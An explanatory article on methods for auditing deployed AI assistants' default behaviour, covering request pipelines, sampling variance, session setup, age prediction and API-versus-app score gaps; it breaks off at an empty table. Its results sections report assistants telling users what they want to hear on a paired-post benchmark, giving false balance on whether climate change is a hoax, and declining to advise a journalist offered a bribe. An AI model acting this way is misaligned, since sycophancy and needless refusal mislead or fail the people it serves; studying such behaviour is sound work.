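# Methods for auditing the default behaviour of deployed AI assistants

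## What an audit of a deployed assistant tests

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers people's written requests using a large language model, a neural network that generates text a fragment at a time. To audit an assistant, a tester sends it a planned set of requests, keeps the replies and scores them against a stated standard. The tester only needs to be able to send it messages. An audit of default behaviour tests what the assistant does for someone who has changed no settings and is not trying to trick it.

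ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Yet much of the evidence about deployed assistants comes from tests that bypass the app and reach the model through a programming interface. People using the app never write to the model directly, so an auditor has to begin by working out what their messages pass through.

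### The path of one request

Suppose a man with a free ChatGPT account asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. Companies do not publish the exact order in which their systems process such a question, and it differs between products, but it is roughly as follows.

The user's account comes first, including his plan, any custom instructions, and the tone setting, whether or not he has changed it. The plan can determine which model answers. When OpenAI brought its GPT-6 models to ChatGPT's main chat window in October 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

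The product then places its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's question, and the user usually doesn't see them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational.

Memory may add more text to the model's input. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes persistent memory, which stores facts about a user, from chat history, which lets the assistant draw on earlier conversations. It lists seven assistants that have one or both, and all but Mistral's have the feature on by default. A user who has previously mentioned kidney trouble may therefore get a different answer about ibuprofen from a user who hasn't.

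The next step is routing, the choice of which model or setting handles the request. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that moved conversations showing acute distress to a model other than the one the user had selected. Heavy use can also change the model. From March 2026, paying users who exhausted their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking were moved to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. An auditor who sends several hundred prompts in an afternoon could reach such a limit and end up testing a weaker model than the one named in the write-up.

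Filters may screen the message before any model answers it. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that Meta AI's app stopped many harmful requests at this stage. The ibuprofen question passes, and the model receives it along with the system prompt and memories. The model may call a tool, such as web search, and that day's results become further input. More filters can check the draft reply, cut it off partway or add a crisis line. Finally, the app formats the text, adds citations and displays it. GPT-6's replies can include interactive charts, so a plain-text copy sometimes leaves out part of what the user saw.

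Wang and colleagues divide this route into nine layers and record how much control they had over each. They could hold the typed prompt, the visible user settings and the tools constant, and strip the formatting from the replies. They had to rely on publicly circulating copies of the hidden system prompt, and they could not see the server software or the exact version of the model. Most outside auditors are in about the same position.

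### The model, the developer system and the consumer product

"We tested Claude" can mean three different things, which Steel and colleagues distinguish as the model, the developer system and the consumer product. The model is the file of weights, the numbers set during training, which hold whatever caution the model has learned. Outsiders can't directly query the weights of a closed assistant. The developer system, which is easy to mistake for the model, is the product that other software reaches through the API, or programming interface. It has its own servers and default settings, and sometimes its own filters. Google's Gemini API, for example, ran a child-safety classifier, while the other companies' APIs did not. The consumer product is the website or app, with the login, memory and full set of safeguards around the model.

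The system an auditor should test depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. A company building a tutoring tool on the API needs an audit of the developer system, while a regulator worried about what the public encounters needs one of the consumer product. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between governance audits, which examine the company; model audits, which test a model before its release; and application audits, which test the products that people build on it. A test of an assistant's default behaviour through its app is an application audit. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes another, of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which required only the ability to send Rufus questions.

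*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) criticises auditors for testing either the model alone or the finished product as a black box, and skipping everything in between. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate classifier labels the combination a crisis, the model writes a crisis response, and a formal report is filed. A test of any one part could miss the escalation, because it comes from how the parts combine.

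An auditor who only wants to know what users receive can test the finished product without examining its components, but the test won't show what caused the result. This matters most when someone has to repair a fault or take responsibility for it. Steel and colleagues found that the ChatGPT app resisted their attacks better than the API did. But the app had mostly answered with a smaller model than the one they reached through the API, and sometimes with a stronger one, so they could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the difference in models explained the gap.

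A snapshot is a model version, usually with a date in its name, that the provider says will stay fixed. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The auditor has to check the documentation to tell them apart, because the form of the name isn't a reliable guide. Among Anthropic's older Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation onward the undated names are snapshots too. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the undated gpt-6-astra as a snapshot.

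Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises fixed weights but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling software around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Providers also retire model names. Wang and colleagues used gpt-5.3-chat-latest for part of their API testing, and OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 10 August 2026, so those tests can't be repeated exactly after that date. The app as a whole has no snapshot, and its maker can change it at any time.

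### Why default behaviour is a distribution

Default behaviour is what an assistant does with its standard settings for a user who is not trying to defeat its safeguards. An assistant gives different answers to the same question, even for one user on one afternoon, so a tester cannot treat its default behaviour as a single fixed response.

Part of the spread comes from the way a language model writes. For each next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score for every candidate. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats. If candidate i has score z_i, its probability is

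exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates and T, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the top-scoring token almost always wins. Higher values give the others more of a chance. Users of an app normally cannot set T. An early draw can also steer everything after it: a reply that opens "Generally no" and one that opens "Usually fine, but" are likely to give the man different advice about his ibuprofen.

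To measure how much scores vary between runs, Wang and colleagues put each question to each assistant five times, always in a new chat. They then calculated test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question get the same score. In the apps it averaged 94.8%, so about one pair of runs in twenty received different scores. For GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, agreement in the app fell to 77.5%. Open-ended advice has more room to vary than answers to these questions, which each have a single correct answer.

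If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of replies to a prompt, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 82% when p is 0.9. An auditor who asks once and gets a bad answer learns that such an answer is possible, but very little about how common it is.

The rest of the spread comes from differences between users. Write c for a configuration (plan, settings, stored memories, date) and p(c) for the rate at which a behaviour appears under it. The rate across everyone on default settings is then

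p = Σ_c w_c × p(c)

where w_c is the share of those users in configuration c. An audit estimates p(c) for the few configurations it covers. The shares sit in company records. To take invented numbers, suppose 90% of users have a free plan whose model gives a certain bad answer 10% of the time, and the other 10% pay for a model that gives it 2% of the time. The overall rate is 9.2%, and an auditor who bought subscriptions would report 2%.

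Product menus make it easy to test a model other than the one users get by default. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for all Plus subscribers in September 2026, but Notebookcheck reported that they could use it only in the Work and Codex tools, and that their best option in the ordinary chat window was still GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing Astra that month would not have shown how the assistant behaved by default for Plus subscribers in the chat window.

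### Where the method comes from

The term "audit" here comes more from research on housing discrimination than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field tests for racial bias among landlords. Later researchers mailed employers closely matched résumés with randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", so that a gap in replies suggested that employers were responding to the name. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the same approach on internet platforms. Its cautionary example was SABRE, an airline booking system whose owner, American Airlines, had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed the bias by looking at the results on screen.

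Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, and each has a counterpart in the testing of assistants.

In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and inspect it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work even if a company agreed to it, since complex code cannot be understood just by reading it, and its behaviour depends on its input data. Their doubt applies even more to a language model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. Some companies publish the weights, but the app around them can remain closed.

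A noninvasive user audit collects information about what real users did and saw, which for assistants means donated chat logs or surveys. It captures real use, but researchers don't assign users to conditions, so causes are hard to establish. The sample also has to include enough people from each relevant group. Surveys have the further problem that memory is unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% when researchers compare what people report with what they did.

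A scraping audit sends repeated automated queries, often in a way no user would. Most API testing of language models works this way. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it does not reproduce the conditions under which people use the assistant.

In a sock puppet audit, software poses as users through invented accounts. This lets the researcher control who the "user" is, but it involves deception and may breach a platform's terms of service. Jarin and colleagues used this design on five assistants in 2026. They invented two people with personal details so unusual that any that reappeared in a reply pointed to the account's memory rather than the model's general knowledge. Fake accounts have become harder to create, though. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that 826 of 1,120 planned sock puppets remained after the others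 failed verification at sign-up.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, which uses paid or volunteer humans instead of software. It costs more, but they thought it carried less legal risk under US computer-misuse law. They found it absurd that using a program to pose as a person might be illegal when people could legally do the same task.

The auditor still works from outside and needs many trials. Matched pairs are still the best tool for isolating a cause, provided the two versions differ only in the feature being tested. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of paired tweets that other researchers had used to test models for bias against African American English. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than its "standard" translation, so a harsher response to the original might have been a reaction to the swearing rather than the dialect.

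Other parts of the classic audit study fit AI assistants badly. A résumé study counts callbacks, but an assistant returns paragraphs that someone has to judge. A housing audit averages over hundreds of landlords, none of whom matters individually, whereas an assistant audit typically concerns one company's product, which may change before the results appear. The classic audit also measures a difference between two groups, while an auditor of default behaviour often wants a level, such as how often the assistant gives unsafe medical advice. A flaw in the prompts or scoring that affects both groups may partly cancel out when the auditor compares them. The same flaw stays in a level, so the choice of prompts matters far more when the auditor is measuring one.

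### The choices every audit makes

Every auditor makes seven choices, deliberately or not: the session, the access route, the prompts, the length of the conversation, the user's history, the scoring and the date. These choices differed greatly across three audits from 2026.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Steel and colleagues | Jarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | New accounts on paid plans; memory off, tools off where possible | New accounts | Accounts for two invented people, under three memory settings |
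| Access route | App and API | App and API (Meta AI: app only) | App |
| Prompts | Items from nine standard benchmarks | Attacks aimed at ten harmful outputs | Chats that disclose personal details, then questions about them |
| Conversation length | One message | Several exchanges | Several exchanges |
| User history | None | None | Planted by the researchers |
| Scoring | Right or wrong, mostly by automatic answer extraction | A language model as judge | A language model as judge |
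| Date | March to May 2026 | Published June 2026 | June and July 2026 |

None of the three columns matches the situation of the man with the ibuprofen question. Wang and colleagues switched memory and tools off to get a clean comparison, which was sensible for their purpose, but those are not the default settings. Steel and colleagues ran adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the assistant break its rules. They state that their attacker does not represent someone naively asking for information, so their success rates don't measure how often ordinary users run into harmful content. Jarin and colleagues used the memory settings that most users have, but they studied what the assistants retain about a person.

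An audit result describes the configuration that was tested, and it can be extended to another only with evidence that it transfers. Wang and colleagues use the term "context validity" for how well a measurement from one setting holds in another. They distinguish it from the realism of the prompts and the task. An auditor can send natural questions through the API and still learn little about how the assistant behaves in the app.

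Arguments from a product's design are a poor substitute for evidence from testing it. Steel and colleagues found that Gemini's app gave way slightly more often than its API, even though they call the API's safety level the floor for every product built on it. That description assumes that added layers never reduce protection. Neumann and Singh give a general reason for caution, which is that components can amplify or cancel one another's effects.

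Direct evidence that results transfer between the API and the app comes from running the same items in both at the same time. Wang and colleagues held their app and API sessions until all were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. With a longer gap, a difference between the app and the API could have reflected a change over time. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a study of social media, for example, used sock puppets to record what users saw in the second half of 2024 but queried the platforms' research APIs between March and June 2025. Some of the posts missing from the APIs had disappeared in the meantime.

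## Setting up a session like a new user's

An auditor who wants to see what a new user sees has to start by choosing an account, a plan, a date of birth and a browser, each of which can change the assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues documented in detail the set-up for their comparison of apps and APIs, but they wanted to hold the session constant, not imitate a new user. Their protocol is a good guide to controlling a session, but it also shows that these controls can move the session far from the default.

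### The account

The first step is to create a new account, because an auditor's own account contains old chats, stored memories and settings the auditor may have forgotten. Wang and colleagues opened five ChatGPT accounts, three Claude accounts and three Google accounts, all anonymous, and gave the accounts at each company the same visible settings. They rotated the five runs of each question among the accounts so that no result depended on a single account.

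Using several accounts gives some protection against A/B tests, in which a company gives a random share of accounts a different version of the product and compares the results. Users normally can't tell which version they have. If a test reaches 10% of accounts, an auditor with one account has a one in ten chance of reporting the experimental version as the normal one. With five accounts, a single account in the test would stand out from the others. But there is a 59% chance that none of the five is in the test, in which case the auditor won't learn that some users get a different version.

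Wang and colleagues checked whether their accounts differed by running the same 200 questions, from a benchmark on social stereotypes, three times on each of three accounts per service. The Claude Haiku accounts scored between 82.8% and 84.0%. Two of the ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9% and 93.8%, and the third scored 90.7%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so they found no reliable account effect. Still, three points is large for a study of small differences, and three accounts are too few to show whether the gap was due to chance.

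Keeping to one subscription plan per company stops an auditor from mixing up products that share a name. Wang and colleagues used the paid plans ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro. Organisations on the Enterprise plan can switch older models back on for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A free account is visibly different. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) mentions that advertisements arrived on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans that February, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted that only paying subscribers had a model selector. An auditor on the free plan at that time had to use whichever model the product supplied, as did every other free user.

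The declared age used to be a formality. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, registered a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old and asked about alcohol. CBS News reported that ChatGPT did not appear to take the date of birth into account. Commbox's *Fake friend* records that the group's best-known figure, 638 harmful responses out of 1,200 (53%), came from a different test, run through the API without a teenager's account. The 53% therefore does not measure how a declared age of 13 affects the answers.

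The version of ChatGPT a user gets now depends on their stated or estimated age. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users who state an age between 13 and 17, or whose estimated age is under 18, in a separate version with stronger safeguards (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). An auditor who enters an adult's date of birth can still be placed in the teen version. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can override the stated date and may draw on the topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account.

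A test account is likely to look odd on all three age-prediction signals, because it is a few days old, may run through the night, and may ask hundreds of exam questions. Wang and colleagues' set included 237 grade-school maths problems. Their Enterprise accounts presumably fell outside a system meant for consumer plans, but an auditor who repeats the work on free accounts should check the age category in the settings before and after every run, because a new estimate can move an account into the teen version halfway through a study. Verifying the account holder's age stops further predictions, but it requires a selfie or an identity document, which an invented person doesn't have. OpenAI also promises in *Our approach to age prediction* to keep refining the prediction model, so two accounts with identical histories could get different categories a few months apart.

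Location and language can affect the result separately. ChatGPT's age prediction was due to reach the European Union weeks after other markets. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox* reports that, after the teen version launched, it was unavailable in the writer's region whatever age they gave. *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024), a report by AI Forensics, which investigates online platforms, found that Microsoft Copilot's election safeguards were triggered by 90% of English prompts about the European elections but only 28% of German ones. Testing only in English would therefore have greatly overstated how cautious Copilot was with German speakers.

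Wang and colleagues sent everything from one network, which keeps differences in location from affecting the comparison but leaves other locations untested. A proxy (a relay computer) in another country changes the IP address the website receives, but not the country where the auditor registered or paid for the account.

### From the browser to the reply

Wang and colleagues switched off memory and chat history and deleted stored conversations before each run, which keeps one test question from affecting the answer to another. A later section covers how much stored history changes answers. Custom instructions should stay blank, since a new user has written none.

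Cookies and other site data can identify a returning visitor even after the account has changed. Wang and colleagues created a new Chrome profile for every browser session in a trial and kept it for that run only, so that the login lasted throughout. Even with a new profile, a website can see the network address and may recognise the machine by its browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and software version.

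The collection software then selected the model, and reselected it before every prompt in case the menu had reset. This prevents an auditor from attributing one model's answers to another, provided the menu is accurate. Hidden routing can still send two requests made under the same menu name to different models.

Tools need the same attention, since search results change from day to day. Wang and colleagues disabled the tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the app and the API, with a request not to use it. This is a weaker control than a switch because the model may still search, and the added sentence becomes part of what the auditor is testing.

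Each question should go into a new chat so that earlier questions and answers aren't part of the input. The paper by Wang and colleagues contradicts itself on this point. It describes software that opens a new conversation before every prompt, but a later appendix describes the 200 stereotype questions going through one session in sequence, with the history building up. A check in the same appendix suggests that this made little difference to the scores. With a new conversation for each question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%. The check covers one benchmark and two of the seven systems.

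One of the apps turned long pasted text into a file attachment, so the software typed the prompts into the box. Once every session was ready, it sent the question to the app and the API within seconds. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a usage limit. The slow pace reduces the risk of triggering bot detection and makes a product less likely to switch a heavy user to a smaller model.

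The last step is to capture the reply. Copying too early captures only part of it, so Wang and colleagues' software checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the reply was complete. It then saved the whole page before extracting the text. Wang and colleagues scored only the plain text, but another auditor can use the saved page to check whether a crisis line or a source link appeared.

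Auditors also need a rule for failed replies. If no reply appeared within 90 seconds, the software refreshed the page, and if a reply was still incomplete after ten minutes, it resubmitted the question in a new chat. It recorded refusals as answers and never retried them. But a safety filter that cuts off a reply partway can look like a technical failure, and a retry would then replace the behaviour the auditor was looking for. The log should therefore keep the failed attempt as well as the successful one.

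### A controlled session or a default one

If the man asking about ibuprofen has just joined, he is probably on a free plan, with web search available and memory switched on but empty. To reproduce Wang and colleagues' session, he would have to pay, pick a model, and switch off search and memory. That setup is further from the default, but an auditor who uses it and gets two different replies can at least rule out a change in the search results as the cause.

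Some changes to the default settings matter more than others. Switching memory off is close to having a new user's empty memory, at least for the first conversation, although the memory feature might add its own instructions even when nothing is stored. Switching search off removes a feature a new user would have, and the reply they would get might come mostly from the pages it finds. Choosing the model by hand overrides the product's own choice, which is part of its default behaviour.

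The purest solution would be a new account for every question, with nothing else changed. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an audit discussed below, would have needed 1,050 of them. A more practical approach is to keep two kinds of session apart:

| Setting | Default session | Controlled session |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free, with paid plans as separate conditions | One plan throughout |
| Age | Adult date of birth; category checked before and after | The same |
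| Memory | On, with stored chats and memories deleted between questions | Off |
| Model | Left to the product | Selected before each prompt |
| Tools | On | Off |
| Suitable claim | How often new users get a certain answer | Whether one factor changes the answer |

An auditor can connect the two by starting from the default session and changing one setting at a time. Suppose there are three plans, and that memory and tools can each be on or off. Testing all 12 combinations with 200 questions and five repeats takes 12,000 chats, or 240 hours for a single stream of queries at Wang and colleagues' maximum pace. Changing one setting at a time takes five configurations and 100 hours, but the auditor would miss an effect that appears only when two settings change together, such as a search tool that behaves differently on a paid plan.

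### Copying by hand or automating the browser

The simplest way to run these sessions is for a person to type the questions and copy the answers. It needs no programming, the browser behaves like any other user's, and the person notices when a warning appears or the model's name changes. However, it is hard to do on a large scale. AI Forensics observed in 2024 that most investigations of chatbots' factual errors were manual and small, and built an automated pipeline to test Copilot on a larger scale.

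The pipeline has four parts. A prompt generator fills the blanks in question templates with names of parties, topics or countries, then translates the results. People review the translations. An orchestrator schedules the prompts and ensures that each runs the required number of times. A scraping module operates a browser through Selenium, a tool for testing websites, and stores the conversations in a database. A proxy router makes the requests appear to come from the chosen country. In the pipeline's first use, 119 templates and 512 names and topics produced 11,164 prompts across five countries and five languages. If copying one exchange took two minutes, a person would need about 372 hours to run each prompt once.

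Automated sessions can run for days, on several accounts at once, without skipping a step, but each exchange isn't much faster. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* collected 4,890 exchanges in about 86 hours, or 57 an hour, with delays added to respect the services' limits. Wang and colleagues' cap works out to 50 an hour. A person could keep up with either rate for an afternoon.

Automation also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues had to write six collectors for three companies' websites, and an operator still had to log in to every account by hand. A page redesign can break a collector. Websites may also detect the software and either block it or behave differently, which is worse because the auditor may not notice. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* avoided Selenium for this reason and instead used a program that moves the mouse, presses keys and finds buttons by comparing images of the screen.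 Terms of service may forbid any of these methods. Auditors can check whether automation changes the replies by having a person enter a random sample of the same questions by hand during the same days. If the two sets of replies differ by more than repeated runs usually do, the automation may be affecting the results.

### Testing age and plan

To isolate the effect of a declared age, an auditor needs accounts that differ only in that age. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used pairs of automated accounts with the same gender, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The pairs ran side by side for an hour a day in December 2025. The date of birth given at registration was the only sign of age, so a consistent difference between the two age groups would point to the declared age as the cause.

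*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity turn children away. Their policies all bar children under 13, except that Google allows them to use Gemini with a parent's consent. Each of the 1,050 experiments, run in December 2025 and January 2026, began in a new private browser window without a login, and the "child" revealed an age in the chat.

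The researchers wrote prompts for children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some prompts stated the age or school year ("i am 9 years old"), while others hinted at it through homework or favourite television programmes. In most experiments the software sent one such prompt, asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, then requested a short poem about dogs to see whether the chat still worked. In the longer experiments it sent all eleven prompts for an age in turn and asked for a guess after each. Every experiment ran three times.

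When the prompt stated the child's age, the chatbots correctly placed the child under 13 in 93% of the short experiments and 99% of the guesses in the long ones. They did so only 19% of the time after a single hint and 42% after six. Yet in 720 experiments with a child, no chatbot blocked the user. Two replies suggested talking to a trusted adult, but neither mentioned permission to use the chatbot.

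The result is strong evidence of how the chatbots respond to a visitor without an account who mentions being nine. The paper also accuses the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because they guessed the ages of teenagers and adults more readily than those of children. That is harder to establish, because the language model makes the guess, but a separate part of the product may be responsible for blocking users, and a correct guess in the chat doesn't show that this part received it. The design would also miss a slower response. ChatGPT's age prediction works on accounts and uses patterns over time, whereas these sessions had no account and ended after a few messages.

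*SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health with 18 chatbots through their APIs. In half of them, it added a system prompt stating that the user was between 13 and 17 and asking for extra care. This method can show how models respond to being told that the user is a teenager, but not whether ChatGPT for Teens works, because that product also has its own age estimates, content controls and notifications to parents. Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate version in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but had not yet been able to test it.

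Using an API in place of an account also affects the evidence on free and paid plans. For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 health conversations on 5 March 2026. Scherr worded prompts on 11 health topics in two ways, one neutral and one mentioning a social media influencer, and ran each prompt 20 times on each of three OpenAI models. The models stood in for levels of access to ChatGPT, and all requests went through the API.

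| Model | Level of access it represented | Average length | Average reading ease (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older free model | 227 words | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Current free model | 305 words | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid model | 423 words | 42.8 |

Scherr concludes that higher tiers give longer and more readable answers, but that these answers are also colder and score higher on an automated measure of bias. The readability finding depends almost entirely on GPT-4o, which is a poor stand-in for a free plan. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, three weeks before Scherr collected the data, and by then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had also withdrawn it in August 2025 and then brought it back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*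 (2026). Without GPT-4o, the paid model's advantage in reading ease shrinks to one point, though its answers are still 39% longer.

Scherr's system prompt also shaped the answers by requiring every reply to include self-help strategies and three recommended websites, which an ordinary user's question would not require. Scherr reports that no reply reached the reading ease recommended for patients, about 60 to 80, but the paper also gives a highest score of 70.21, which is within that range. The model and the wording together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the bias scores, so the bias result is weaker than it sounds.

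The study's results apply to three models under one set of instructions, and Scherr acknowledges that app users may see something different. A direct comparison of the free and paid plans would send the same health questions at the same time through several accounts on each plan, with matching ages and locations. It would keep each plan's default model and tools, because those are part of what subscribers pay for.

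## Whether the API can stand in for the app

Most studies of AI assistants reach the model through the API, mainly because it is much faster. Wang and colleagues took six of their nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from a public leaderboard. The full versions of those six contain 28,659 questions. Their app sessions allowed 50 questions an hour, so asking one assistant each question five times would take about four months. They used a cut-down set of 858 questions, which takes 86 hours. An API can process many requests at once. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 800 requests to Anthropic's API as a single batch, at half the normal price, and got the replies in about 15 minutes. When they tried to automate the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, their software could not post any queries, so they had to enter every prompt by hand.

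The API also gives an auditor more control. The auditor chooses the model, writes the system prompt and sets the temperature, and the input contains no stored memories.

An API result describes the app only if both serve the same model with equivalent instructions and settings, and nothing else the app adds affects the behaviour being audited. An outside auditor can't check those conditions directly, so they have to compare scores from the API and the app instead.

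Proof News, a news organisation that had been testing how AI models answer voters' questions, made an early comparison of Claude's API and app. Claude would not say through the API whether climate change is a hoax and claimed there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while in the app it emphatically rejected the idea. The reporter also asked what a journalist should do when an official offers a bribe to suppress a story, and Claude declined to advise through the API. Anthropic updated the API while the reporter was working on the article, and the new version recommended refusing the money.

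With so few answers, ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the difference, and the update shows that a change over time can look like a difference between the API and the app. Firmer evidence came from Anthropic and Meta, which told Proof News that the election safeguards in their chatbots were not part of their APIs.

### The same questions through both routes

Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems by asking every question five times and sending it to the app and the API within seconds of each other. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. The leaderboard benchmarks they used cover school maths, science, general knowledge and common sense. They also used 200 questions on social stereotypes (BBQ), 200 on specialist facts (AA-Omniscience) and 100 pairs of posts about personal conflicts (AITA).

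Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app. All seven systems scored higher through the API, and the gap ranged from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, accuracy was higher through the API in 52, equal in four and higher through the app in seven. Two of those seven differences were statistically significant, both for GPT-5.3 Instant.

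The average gap is less certain beyond these nine benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' main statistical model lets the gap differ from one benchmark to the next, and it gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. A second analysis treats the nine benchmarks as fixed and resamples only the questions, which gives an interval of 2.8 to 3.6 points. The wider interval is the right one for predicting the gap on another benchmark, because the narrower one applies only to these nine.

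AITA is the closest of the nine to an audit of default behaviour. Each pair consists of a post from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where readers sided with the poster, and a rewritten version where the poster is in the wrong. An assistant fails if it sides with the poster both times, since it is then agreeing with whoever is asking.

| System | Pairs passed, API | Pairs passed, app | Rank, API | Rank, app |
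|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6% | 78.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 66.8% | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 75.6% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 68.1% | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 66.2% | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 70.6% | 7 | 3 |

Claude Haiku failed 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an API study would have missed about half of its sycophancy (its tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The AITA benchmark accounts for much of the overall average gap. Across the other eight benchmarks, the gap averages 2.3 points.

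The ranks in the table show a second problem. GPT-5.3 Instant is last through the API and third in the app. Wang and colleagues measured how well the two orderings match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. Identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For AITA the squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52.

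That average combines benchmarks where the systems scored almost the same with benchmarks where they differed widely. On GSM8K, the maths benchmark, ρ was only 0.07, but every system scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so tiny differences decided the order. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, ρ was 0.96. Large differences between models remained when switching between the API and the app, but small ones often didn't. AITA is more worrying because its scores were well spread and the order still changed.

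Replies were also more consistent through the API. Test-retest agreement averaged 96.9%, 2.1 points higher than in the apps, so two runs disagreed about 3 times in 100 through the API and about 5 times in 100 in the apps. ChatGPT had the largest gaps, at 5.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant, while no Claude or Gemini system had a gap above 1.6. An auditor who uses API runs to decide how many repeats to collect may therefore plan too few for the app.

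Wang and colleagues compare the accuracy gap between the app and the API with the effect of changing models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap averaged 5.0 points. Through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction. This gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that app users are one model generation behind, because the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

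The largest gap in any capability test was on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. This result also calls for caution, because all five runs took place on 8 March and the size of the gap varied a lot between them. A temporary fault or an experiment by OpenAI that day could have caused much of it.

### Imitating the app through the API

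If the gap came from settings that outsiders can copy, auditors could keep using the API and configure it like the app. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways.

For the five systems whose app system prompts were publicly circulating, agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4% when a copy of the prompt was placed before the same questions. This was close to the apps' 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not significant. The system prompts may therefore explain much of why app replies vary more than API replies.

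Accuracy came no closer. Wang and colleagues give the average gap, ignoring direction, as 6.5 points before adding the system prompts and 6.4 after. The individual results in their appendix average out lower, at 3.8 and 4.2 points, but they support the same conclusion. They also show why the average hardly moved:

| System and benchmark | API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
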